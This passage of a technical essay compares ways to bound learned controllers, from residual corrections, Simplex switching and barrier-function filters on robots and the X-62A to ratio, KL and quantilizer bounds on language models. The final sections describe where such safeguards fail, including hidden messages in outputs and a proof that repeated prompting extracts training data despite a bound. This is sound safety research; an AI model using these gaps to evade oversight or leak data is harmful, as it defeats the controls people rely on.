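The same bound can also give a correction much more influence on one robot than on another. Xiao and colleagues recommend 0.5 for one set of simulated tasks and 0.1 for another, on a scale where 1 is normally the largest command. Each command to their robots specifies a small movement from the current position. A correction of 0.5 can cancel a baseline movement of the same size, and corrections in the same direction at every step can add up to move the hand a long way. Commands to Ankile and colleagues' humanoid specify a target position for each joint, so a constant correction shifts the target by a constant amount, and the robot stops when it gets there.

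Researchers usually choose these bounds by trying several and keeping the one that performs best. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) tuned *Policy Decorator* as a comparison by trying bounds from 0.05 to 0.5, depending on the task. A bound chosen this way may suit the task well, but it isn't guaranteed to be safe.

### Applying the correction only when it helps

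*Policy Decorator* found that only a few critical moments in a task needed adjustment. Many designs therefore use a *gate*, a rule that decides when the correction applies and how strongly. The gate allows a fairly wide bound at those moments without giving the learned component the same authority throughout the task.

Some gates depend on the stage of the task. Yang and Das apply the correction only while the microrobot touches the cell, because the baseline already approaches the cell reliably and a learned correction might spoil the approach. Other gates depend on whether the system is failing or likely to perform poorly. *ReCoVLA* (2026) describes a correction that acts only when the system detects a failure. Abbas and colleagues use a similar gate for a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 controls. A statistical model estimates the plant's underlying condition, and the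 correction acts only in conditions where the expected performance is poor. *VITAL* uses training to get a milder version of this effect, rewarding better driving in difficult situations and pulling the correction towards zero where the baseline does well.

A gate can also respond to measured performance. Jayasinghe and colleagues, whose system helps robots recover from sudden changes such as a heavier load, set the overall gain on the correction by

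$$\text{gain} = g_{\min} + k\,\frac{J^* - \bar J}{J^* - J_{\min}}$$

and clip the result to a fixed range. J* is the normal level of performance, J̄ is the recent average, and J_min is the lowest level since the trouble began. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) At normal performance, the gain is at its minimum. At the lowest point, the fraction is about 1, so a mild fault can receive as much gain as a severe one.

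How much the correction helped depended on the fault. When a simulated four-legged robot became 15% heavier, the correction cut the time it took to regain half of its lost performance from 1,950 steps to 168. When the robot's motors weakened to 76% of normal strength, the correction raised long-run performance only from 43% to 67% of the normal level, while PEARL, a method that trains on varied conditions beforehand, reached 91%. On two physical robots, the correction cut recovery time by 19.5%.

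In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026), the gate responds only to a sustained fall in performance. The gain shrinks by a fraction λ at every step and grows by a fixed amount κ only while average performance is well below its best. It therefore fades to zero when there is no fault, and approaches κ/λ during a lasting fault unless it reaches its ceiling first. The method raised total reward by about 66% for a simulated running robot and 53% for a simulated humanoid, both with moderate faults.

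Both gates measure how badly the robot is performing, but not the cause. If the correction itself is degrading performance, the gate increases the correction's gain, which can degrade performance further until the gain reaches its ceiling. Jayasinghe and colleagues also weaken any part of the correction that opposes the baseline. This prevents some harmful interference, but it does not weaken a correction that pushes too hard in the same direction as the baseline.

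*CereVLA* (Zeng, Liang et al., 2026) instead predicts whether each correction will help. Its corrections are learned from expert demonstrations rather than reward, so a correction may resemble what the expert did but still lead to failure. At each step, one model predicts how the baseline's action and the corrected action would each change the robot's progress. A separate classifier, trained on simulated replays of the same five steps with and without the correction, uses recent progress to predict whether the correction will do harm. CereVLA blocks the correction only if both predict harm and the predicted difference in progress is large enough. The robot then takes the baseline's action.

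The researchers ran each version from the same starting positions, so they could count the attempts that the correction rescued and the ones that it spoiled. These are the results for a small VLA on ten long simulated tasks:

| Version | Success rate | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 46.25% | – | – |
| Correction without the gate | 46.50% | 13.25% | 13.00% |
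| Correction with the gate | 55.00% | 15.50% | 6.75% |

Without the gate, the correction changed the outcome of about a quarter of attempts but left the success rate almost unchanged, because it caused about as many failures as it prevented. Swapping old failures for new ones could be a serious loss where people already know how the baseline fails and have prepared for it.

With a stronger VLA that succeeded 92% of the time, the gate raised the success rate of the corrected version only from 93.0% to 93.2%. Zeng and colleagues also tested a real arm on putting an orange in a basket, with 40 attempts per version. The baseline succeeded in 23, the ungated correction in 33 and the gated correction in 36. The gain from the correction is fairly convincing. The gate added only three more successes, and the team tested the versions in separate batches, so that further gain may be chance.

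### Widening the bound as evidence accumulates

A cautious designer might start with a narrow bound and widen it as the correction shows good results. *Policy Decorator* introduces its correction gradually, and Xiao and colleagues adjust their bound during training, but both follow a schedule. A schedule increases the learned component's influence after a certain amount of training, regardless of the results. Statistical methods can make the increase depend on results instead.

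*Conservative exploration* gives the learner a budget for failures. The designer requires that total reward never fall more than, say, 5% below what the baseline alone would have earned. Suppose the baseline succeeds in 80% of runs, and a run with a wider bound might earn nothing. After n runs with the baseline and m with the wider bound, the rule requires

$$0.8\,n \ge 0.95 \times 0.8\,(n + m)$$

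which means n must be at least 19m. The robot can therefore try the wider bound about once in every 20 runs at first. Each success adds to the budget, so a good correction soon earns more trials. The rule protects total reward but not any single run, so it suits a robot that drops packages better than one that could injure someone.

*Safe policy improvement* tests a new policy before it replaces the baseline. The designer calculates a lower confidence limit on the new policy's performance, a value that its true performance very probably exceeds, and accepts the policy only if this limit is above the baseline's performance. A stricter version also keeps the baseline's action in any situation where the data contain too few examples.

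The test needs a lot of data. If a policy succeeds in 20 runs out of 20, as the microrobot apparently did with the 15% limit, the designer can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is at least about 86%. That would justify replacing a baseline that succeeds 80% of the time but not one that succeeds 90%. To show that a policy fails in less than 1% of runs, the designer would need about 300 successes in a row. Trying several bounds and keeping the best requires a stricter test, since one may do well by luck.

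Simulation can supply the runs more easily. Huh's method proposes a correction for a given state, then compares it with the baseline's action in a separate set of 256 simulated futures. It keeps the correction only if the estimated cost is lower. Huh shows that if each cost estimate can be wrong by up to e, the estimated reduction must exceed 2e to guarantee a real one, but the method accepts any estimated reduction, however small. The simulated futures also come from a model fitted to data, so a flaw in the model could lead the method to accept a harmful correction.

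*Conformal methods* use past runs to set a limit that a new run will rarely exceed, without assuming a particular probability distribution. For example, an engineer could run a robot 99 times and record its largest error in each run. If the 100th run happens under the same conditions, its largest error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest of those recorded. The engineer could widen the bound only if that 95th smallest error is comfortably within the safe range.

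The 99 runs were collected with the old bound, so they can't guarantee anything about a wider one, and the engineer has to collect new runs at each width. A simulator can avoid this by replaying the same cases at many widths. The standard method for choosing among those widths assumes that harm never decreases as the bound grows, but the microrobot's failure rate fell from 90% to zero before rising to 15%.

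### What a poor baseline rules out

A small correction can't reach an action far from the baseline's, however good the training. Suppose the loss for an action is the square of its distance from the best one, and the correction is at most 0.1. If the baseline is off by 0.1, the correction can remove all of the loss. If the baseline is off by 0.2, it can remove 75%, and if the baseline is off by 1, only 19%.

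A similar limit applies to a whole task. Huh proves that the total difference in cost between the corrected policy and the baseline is the sum of the expected differences that the correction makes at each step. If changing an action by one unit can change the later cost by at most L, then over T steps

$$|\,\text{cost with correction} - \text{cost of baseline}\,| \le T L \varepsilon$$

The same expression limits both the possible gain and the possible harm, so narrowing the bound to reduce the harm also lowers the maximum gain. L is small for a heating system, where half a degree makes little difference, and very large for a hand closing near the edge of a ball, where a few millimetres determine whether the robot succeeds. This sensitivity helps explain how small corrections could quadruple a success rate in Ankile and colleagues' experiments and spoil so many attempts in Zeng and colleagues'.

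A baseline with a low success rate may still be close enough for a bounded correction to fix. In *DreamVLA*, the humanoid's baseline never picked up an object. Its motion was nearly right, but it tracked the planned movement imprecisely and didn't account for the force needed to lift something. Learned corrections fixed both problems. *Policy Decorator* also worked with some low-scoring baselines, although its designers consider a very poor one not worth improving.

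A baseline with the wrong strategy is harder to correct. If it always passes an obstacle on the left, and the better route is on the right, small changes to its path still take the robot left, and paths between the two routes hit the obstacle. Training on reward would then steer the robot away from ever crossing over. Ankile and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it can't discover fundamentally different strategies while remaining stable.

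One way around the limit is to change the baseline. Xiao and colleagues let their VLA begin each task, had the correction take over partway through, and retrained the VLA on the successful attempts. In the real cube task, the retrained VLA succeeded in all 30 attempts, compared with 10 of 30 for a version retrained on human demonstrations. In simulation, retraining raised another model's average success on four tasks from 71.8% to 96.6%. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* also proposes building lasting corrections into the baseline, so that the learned correction can return to zero, ready for the next fault.

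Retraining lets the gains add up over successive rounds, but the policy can also drift further from the original, even if every correction stays within its bound. Retraining a network can also change its behaviour in situations that the new data don't cover, and bounding the correction doesn't limit those changes. An engineer who began with a verified baseline would have to verify the retrained policy after every round.

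## Is it better to limit the correction, filter the action or switch controllers?

If a robot's baseline has the wrong strategy, a bounded correction can't fix it. Some designers therefore let the learned component run the whole system, and either switch to a simpler controller when danger is near or use a safety filter to replace a dangerous command with the nearest safe one. A less familiar method restricts the structure of the learned component so that no setting of its weights can make the system unstable.

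### Switching to a simpler controller

Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) presents it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting as an example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program works, but can't prove it for a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A simple check then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

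A flight controller is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to execute a command only if the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. It has a complex modern controller and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's, a design with more than 25 years of service. The modern controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

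In an example of this method adapted from Hobbs and colleagues, a cart is heading for a wall. It can speed up or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared, so at speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop. Before each step, the software predicts where the learned controller's command would take the cart. If the cart could still stop in time from there, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup controller brakes as hard as it can. At 2 m/s, all of the learned controller's commands go through until the wall is about 2 metres away.

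The backup doesn't have to be good at the task, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* also points out. For example, braking keeps the cart safe even though it stops the deliveries. This is a big advantage over a bounded correction.

The intervention can be abrupt. If the learned controller always commands full acceleration, the cart goes straight from that to full braking. If control then returns as soon as the cart is safe, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the motors. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control forever once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Their version retrains the neural network after an unsafe command and can then return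 control to it. They tested it on a simulated rover and an artificial pancreas.

### What the switch depends on

Engineers can work out in advance which states the backup can recover from, but this becomes intractable for complicated systems. Alternatively, the system can simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every step. This needs only a short simulation, but the simulation becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

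Checking each manoeuvre at run time also means that the backup itself no longer needs a proof, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. The system keeps the last recovery plan that passed the check and follows it if the backup fails to produce a new safe one. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. The proof depends on the simulation model and the checking software.

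If the model is wrong, the switch may come too late. Suppose the cart's worn brakes deliver only 80% of their normal force. If the backup takes over 2 metres from the wall at 2 m/s, the cart hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. An extra safety distance would prevent this but would also make the backup intervene more often when nothing is wrong. Designers can keep these unnecessary interventions rare if their model is good. In simulations of a small electricity grid, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that control switched only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

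### Switching in real aircraft

Aviation engineers call this family of methods *run time assurance*, and it has already saved pilots. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

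The system predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and acts when that path comes too close to the terrain. This avoids the weakness of the F-15's first monitor, which reacted to the current acceleration and disengaged the network too late.

False alarms were a major concern. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last moment when a recovery could still clear the ground. In the system's requirements, "do no harm" and "do not interfere" both ranked above preventing collisions.

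The X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, has used switching to protect against machine-learned pilots. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The trips date from the late 1990s, and engineers left them unchanged when they installed machine-learning software in 2022. The test school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", but then slowly improve.

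The learned pilots flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Run time assurance allows such rapid changes because the protection stays the same.

DVIDS, the US military's media service, says the safety pilots never had to activate the safety switch during the dogfights. This doesn't show how often the automatic trips occurred. Twenty-one flights without an accident would show, with 95% confidence, only that the accident rate was below about 13% per flight. The tests also had more protection than most robots have. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explains that the X-62A's trips confine experiments to a smaller range of conditions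 than the aircraft can handle, and the last backup is a trained pilot.

Bennet (2026) reports two more flight campaigns with the X-62A. The Air Force Test Center says that one of them tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Unmanned aircraft also now have an industry standard for run time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues say that its first version was based on Simplex and that a later one made it possible to use filters.

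### Control barrier functions and the nearest safe action

A filter usually tests commands with a *control barrier function*, h(x). It is a measure of how much safety margin is left in state x. It is zero or more in every safe state and negative outside. The filter lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the command must not reduce it. For h to be a control barrier function, every safe state must have at least one available command that meets this condition.

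At each step, the filter finds the command closest to the learned one that meets it:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u \in U}\ \|u - u_{\text{learned}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

U is the set of commands that the motors can deliver. If the learned command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

For the cart, a natural choice of h is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/2. While the cart moves towards the wall, d falls at rate v, and speed changes at rate u. This gives ḣ = −v(1 + u). With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

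$$u \le \frac{h}{v} - 1$$

Suppose the learned controller commands full acceleration, u = 1, at 2 m/s:

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance h | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8 m | 1 (unchanged) |
| 5 m | 3 m | 0.5 |
| 4 m | 2 m | 0 (constant speed) |
| 2.5 m | 0.5 m | −0.75 |
| 2 m | 0 m | −1 (full braking) |

The filter starts to reduce full acceleration 6 metres from the wall and intervenes more smoothly than the switch, which would not act until about 2 metres. A larger α would make the filter intervene later and more abruptly.

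Choosing h is the hard part. The distance d alone wouldn't work because a command affects distance only through speed, so the condition would contain no u for the filter to adjust. For complicated machines, finding a function that covers most of the safe states can be as hard as finding a Lyapunov function. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend keeping a backup controller for when the optimisation finds no safe command.

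Filters of this kind have now flown on the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights in September 2024 in which a human pilot tried to break the safety limits. The filter blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, and it passed all 14 test points. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a filter to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation. The flight results are good evidence that the filter works on a fast jet, though a learned controller's unsafe commands may differ from a human pilot's.

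### When the filter's model is wrong

The filter needs a model to predict how each command will change h. In *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024) prove that without a model of how the system moves on its own, no method can guarantee safety from the present measurement alone. A very short history of recent states and commands is enough, though, if the designers know roughly how commands affect the system. The filter can then measure the effect of the last command and adjust the command accordingly.

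In *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024) tested filters on a small radio-controlled racing car that learned to drive back and forth in a square arena while avoiding the walls and a hazard in the middle. The car averaged 146.1 safety violations without a filter. Three filters that corrected for model errors in different ways reduced the average to between 2.07 and 7.33 violations, but none eliminated them. The filters also cut the average trip from 5.42 seconds to about 3.4.

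One response is to learn the model's errors during operation. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, do this with a neural network and use conformal prediction to estimate how large the network's error may be. The filter becomes more conservative when the uncertainty is large. They flew a 38-gram drone around obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. The guarantee holds with a set probability and under assumptions about how smoothly the system behaves. The method also puts a learned component inside the safety check, which makes the check harder to verify.

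### How often filters override the learner

A filter that changes most commands is doing much of the controlling. In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) add a bounded correction to a conventional controller, then pass the result through a filter that requires a learned Lyapunov function to fall at a minimum rate. They measured how often the filter changed commands on simulated robot arms.

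| Simulated arm | Share of steps on which the filter intervened |
|---|---|
| Two joints, no friction or payload | about 9% |
| Seven joints, trained from scratch | 36% |
| Seven joints, training resumed from an earlier version | about 70% |

The same researchers' companion paper, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, cites the 70% figure as a problem with complex arms. The detailed results suggest training history mattered more. The rate stayed near 70% under nine different rewards and test conditions when training resumed from the earlier version, but was about half that when training started afresh. Cirrincione and Fagiolini explain that the learned function had adapted to the old policy, so the filter resisted any departure from it.

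Even 36% is high for corrections that never exceeded 1.4% of the arm's torque capacity. But the filter was enforcing a rate of improvement, not avoiding collisions, so an override doesn't mean it prevented an accident. The learned correction also had little room to help, since the baseline already used an exact model of the arm. The complete system's tracking error was 1.7% larger than the baseline's.

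The filter could also cause trouble itself. On a two-joint arm carrying 0.4 kg, the full system cut the tracking error by 53%. With no payload, the error rose from 0.5 radians to 22, which is more than three full turns. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace this partly to the filter's formula:

$$\tau_{\text{safe}} = \tau - \frac{\max(0,\; b\cdot\tau - c)}{\|b\|^2}\, b$$

The list b gives the effect of each joint's torque on the Lyapunov function, and c is the upper limit on b·τ. When b is close to zero, the motors have almost no effect on the function, and dividing by the square of b turns a tiny error into a huge torque. Turning off the filter in such states reduced the instability but didn't remove it, so the learned policy probably contributed too. The 10 newton-metre cap on the correction didn't limit the filter's torque, because the filter acted after the cap.

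### Making every setting stable

The *Youla parameterisation* protects stability by restricting the information that the learned component receives, without checking any commands at run time.

Take the earlier system in which the error grows by 20% per step, and add an outside disturbance w, such as wind:

$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u + w$$

The controller predicts each new x from its model and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. If the model is exact, the difference is w. The learned component Q receives only these differences, and the controller adds its output to the baseline:

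$$u = -0.7x + Q(\text{past } w), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = 0.5x + Q(\text{past } w) + w$$

Q can't change the wind, so unlike an ordinary correction, it can't influence its own later inputs. If Q is stable, meaning that bounded inputs give bounded outputs, x also stays bounded. For linear systems, this restriction excludes no useful linear controller, because every linear controller that stabilises the system corresponds to some stable Q.

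Q can be a neural network. An ordinary network that receives only the last ten differences is always stable in this sense, so training can set its weights freely. A recurrent network, which feeds its output back into itself, might become unstable. Researchers therefore build recurrent versions from formulas that give a stable network for any values of its trainable parameters.

Stability alone doesn't keep the system in a safe region. If w is at most 0.1 and Q can amplify it tenfold, the error can reach 2.2, compared with 0.2 for the baseline alone. The method also assumes that the motors can deliver any command. If they can't, Q may use up power that the baseline needs for recovery.

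The guarantee weakens if the model is wrong. Suppose the error actually grows by 30% per step. The difference is then w + 0.1x, so Q's output affects its own later input. The loop stays stable for any Q that amplifies its input less than fourfold, but a Q that simply multiplies the last difference by 5 makes the loop unstable. The designer therefore needs a bound on Q's gain if the model may be wrong.

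### Is a large action more dangerous than a small one?

The methods differ in what engineers have to get right and in how much they let the learned component do:

| Method | What engineers must verify | What an error there can cause | How it intervenes | What the learner may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | The baseline with every permitted correction | Larger errors than predicted | Cuts off the excess | Adjust the baseline slightly |
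| Switching | The switching rule, and either the backup or each of its plans | A late switch or needless interruptions | Abruptly | Anything while recovery is possible |
| Safety filter | The barrier function, the model and that a safe command always exists | Missed dangers, blocked safe actions or harmful changes | Usually gradually | Anything that passes the test |
| Youla parameterisation | The model, the baseline and the stability of Q | Feedback that destabilises the system | Not at all | Respond to disturbances in any stable way |

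The main argument for filters is that the size of a correction is a poor measure of its danger. Ten metres from the wall, the cart can safely accelerate as hard as possible, but if the baseline holds a constant speed and the correction is limited to 0.1, the learned component can accelerate the cart only slightly. At 2 metres and 2 m/s, the baseline has to brake fully, and a correction of 0.1 in the wrong direction makes the cart hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s. The same limit is therefore too strict far from the wall and too loose near it. The baseline can prevent the collision by starting to brake at about 2.2 metres, but it then has to keep a larger braking margin all the time.

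One advantage of a size limit is that it needs no accurate test for danger while the system runs. If the distance sensor reads a metre too far, the cart's filter will let it reach the wall at up to 1.4 m/s. A baseline that uses the same sensor may also stop too late, but a size limit restricts how much worse a bad learned component can make the problem. When a filter or switch misses a danger, the learned component can use the system's full power.

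Size limits suit tasks where a good baseline exists and danger is hard to recognise. Filters and switches are better for dangers that engineers can measure well, such as collisions with walls or the ground, and they let the learner find strategies that small corrections would rule out. Blocking danger is harder for guardrails on language-model agents, because they have to recognise a harmful action first.

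Designers can combine the methods, as the F-15 team did with its limiter and monitor, but the order matters. If the filter acts last, its changes can exceed the size limit on the correction, as they did on the two-joint arm. If the size limit acts last and covers the filter's changes, it can block a large command that the system needs to stay safe. It is safer to apply the size limit only to the learned component's output and give the filter a separate one, large enough for every emergency manoeuvre the engineers have verified.

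## What would bound a language model's departure from a trusted one?

A safety filter for a cart can measure the distance to the wall, but nobody has a comparable test for whether code or medical advice is harmful. Some harms also leave no visible trace. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image that no inspection of the image will reveal.

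Designers can instead limit how far a model departs from a *base model* that people already trust. They don't need to define harm to do this. The guarantee depends on how they measure the departure.

### What a ratio bound guarantees

Let P₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives the output y to some prompt, and P(y) the probability that the adjusted model gives it. A ratio bound of c means that P(y) ≤ cP₀(y) for every possible output. Adding this up over any set H of harmful outputs gives

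$$P(H) = \sum_{y \in H} P(y) \;\le\; c \sum_{y \in H} P_0(y) = c\,q$$

where q is the probability that the base model produces something in H. If c is 100 and q is one in a million, the adjusted model does the harm at most once in 10,000 answers.

The inequality holds for every set of outputs at once, so it covers harms nobody has thought of. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proves it in this form and measures the bound in bits. A bound of k bits means c = 2^k, so a ratio of c = 100 is about 6.6 bits.

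The same limit applies to useful outputs. If the base model finds a certain proof once in a million attempts, an adjusted model with a ratio bound of 100 can find it at most once in 10,000. But raising a success rate from 5% to 90% needs a ratio of only 18. Ratio bounds therefore suit training that makes a model do reliably what it already does sometimes.

The guarantee weakens as q grows, and q differs from prompt to prompt. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the base model misbehave 2% of the time, a ratio bound of 100 allows the adjusted model to misbehave every time. It is also hard to show that q is small. Even for a single prompt, it takes about three million harmless answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that q is below one in a million. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, speed up part of this work by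 searching first among the continuations most likely to be harmful. Their method is best at proving small lower bounds on q, which can rule out a bad base model, but the ratio guarantee requires an upper bound.

### Why KL divergence guarantees much less

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the adjusted model's outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)}$$

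To find out what it guarantees, sort all outputs into harmful and harmless, and let p be the adjusted model's probability of harm. Merging outputs into groups can't increase the KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL} \;\ge\; p\,\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The right-hand side equals p ln(1/q), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is at most ln 2. Therefore

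$$p \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}$$

If the KL divergence is 5 nats and q is one in a million, the bound is 5.69/13.82, or 41%, so a harm that occurs in one in a million of the base model's answers could occur in about two in five of the new model's.

A model could reach the calculated worst case by doing the harm 41% of the time and otherwise answering exactly as the base model would. The logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's would be about 12.9 for harmful outputs and −0.5 for the rest, which averages to 5 nats over the model's outputs.

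The short formula is too loose for very small divergences, because ln 2 alone contributes 5%. Under the longer inequality, a designer must keep the KL divergence below about 0.00036 nats to hold the chance of harm to one in 10,000, as the ratio bound of 100 does. No event's probability could then differ between the two models by more than about 1.3 percentage points, so training could improve very little.

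Vyas and colleagues prove a better result under an extra condition. If the logarithm of the ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average, except with probability δ, then

$$P(H) \;\le\; e^{(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{KL}}\,q + \delta$$

With 5 nats and a small ε, the first term is only about 1.5 in 10,000. But someone has to show that the condition holds, and with a δ of 1%, the guarantee can't go below 1%. The model that does harm 41% of the time fails the condition badly, because its log ratio is never near the average.

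### How the bounds grow with length

Designers may find it easiest to bound the ratio for each token, but such limits compound over an answer. If each token can be at most 1.01 times as likely as under the base model, a 500-token answer can be

$$1.01^{500} \approx 145$$

times as likely. After about 1,390 tokens the factor passes a million, and the bound no longer says anything about a one-in-a-million harm. To keep the ratio for the whole answer at 100, the limit per token would have to be about 1.009 for 500 tokens and 1.0009 for 5,000.

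How quickly the bound on risk grows over a series of answers depends on the kind of harm. Suppose every answer meets a ratio bound of 100, and q is one in a million for every prompt. If a single bad answer is enough to cause the harm, the risks add up, so the total over 50 answers is at most 0.5%. If the harm comes from a combination of answers, such as a password leaked a few letters at a time, the ratios multiply, so the bound reaches a factor of a million after three answers.

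### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) applies a ratio bound to an agent that chooses actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes how the agent starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation. The agent ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top 10% and picks one of them at random. Each remaining action becomes ten times as likely and the others become impossible, so the ratio bound is 10. If the agent keeps only the top 1%, the bound is 100.

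Expected costs rise by at most the same factor. Suppose people in that job cause a million-pound accident once in a million decisions. Their expected cost is £1 per decision, and the expected cost for an agent that picks at random from the top 1% is at most £100. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would have no such limit, because that action might cause the accident. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the random choice to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on costs gets a better expected score.

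The guarantee weakens when the agent decides repeatedly. Three choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences by choosing a whole policy at once.

The base distribution also has to be safe. According to *when to use quantilization*, the method relies on people accounting for their own frequent mistakes in the objective, although they may forget other failures. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting how hard an agent optimises would reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile. That seems right for tasks that need plans people would almost never think of. But performance could drop only slightly on routine work, where a good plan may already be among the best 1% of what people do.

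### Near access-free generation

Vyas and colleagues wanted to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. For each work, the natural base model is one that never had access to it, because any resemblance would then be a coincidence. Training a separate model without each work would be far too expensive, so they split the data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. Whatever the work, one of the two models has never seen it. They combine the two models' probabilities, P₁ and P₂, as follows:

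$$P(y) = \frac{\min\{P_1(y),\,P_2(y)\}}{Z}$$

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is also the *overlap* between the two models, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no output in common. After the division, no output is more than 1/Z times as likely as it is under either model.

For example, suppose the two models each recite a different memorised text half the time and otherwise behave identically. Neither model ever recites the other's text, so the minimum is zero for both texts and the combined model never recites either. The ratio bound in this case is only 2.

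In an image test, the researchers added copies of two pictures to a standard training set until the copies made up about 2% of it. A model trained on the whole set reproduced both pictures. They then rejected any image that was more than 2^500 times as likely under this model as under one of the half-data models. This removed 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 later samples was a copy.

Even with a ratio as large as 2^500, an exact copy of the picture is practically impossible. By their estimate, a model that had never seen the picture would produce it exactly with a probability of about 2^−7680, and multiplying that by 2^500 raises it only to about 2^−7180.

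The language results show why this success doesn't carry over to other harms. With two models of 350 million parameters, the ratio bound averaged 0.228 bits per token, and the text had about 3.2 bits of uncertainty per token. Over 500 tokens, the bound grows to about 114 bits. The chance that a model reproduces an unseen 500-token passage is around 2^−1600, so copying remains extremely unlikely. But a one-in-a-million harm corresponds to only 20 bits, and the bound exceeds that in fewer than 90 tokens, after which it no longer rules the harm out. These figures assume that every token is close to the average, an extrapolation Vyas and colleagues call crude. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either of its parts, with a loss of 3.16 against 3.20, but it requires training and running two models.

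In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that models can satisfy the definition and still let users copy training data word for word. One proof uses many prompts. Suppose, for example, that the base model answers every question with a fair coin flip, and the adjusted model gives the right answer 50.5% of the time when asked for a particular bit of a secret file. The adjusted model is then only 1.01 times as likely as the base model to give the right answer. But a user who asks 100,000 times and takes the majority answer gets that bit right more than 99.9% of the time, and can then do the same for the next bit. Cohen shows that a user can recover the whole dataset this way under any nonzero bound.

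The other proof needs only one prompt. Suppose the training method stores each work under a short description of its ideas. Given that description, the model trained on the work always reproduces it, while the other model has only a minute chance of doing so and almost always outputs something else. The work is then the only output both models could give. The smaller of its two probabilities therefore equals Z, and dividing by Z gives the work a probability of 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because 1/Z is extremely large for that prompt.

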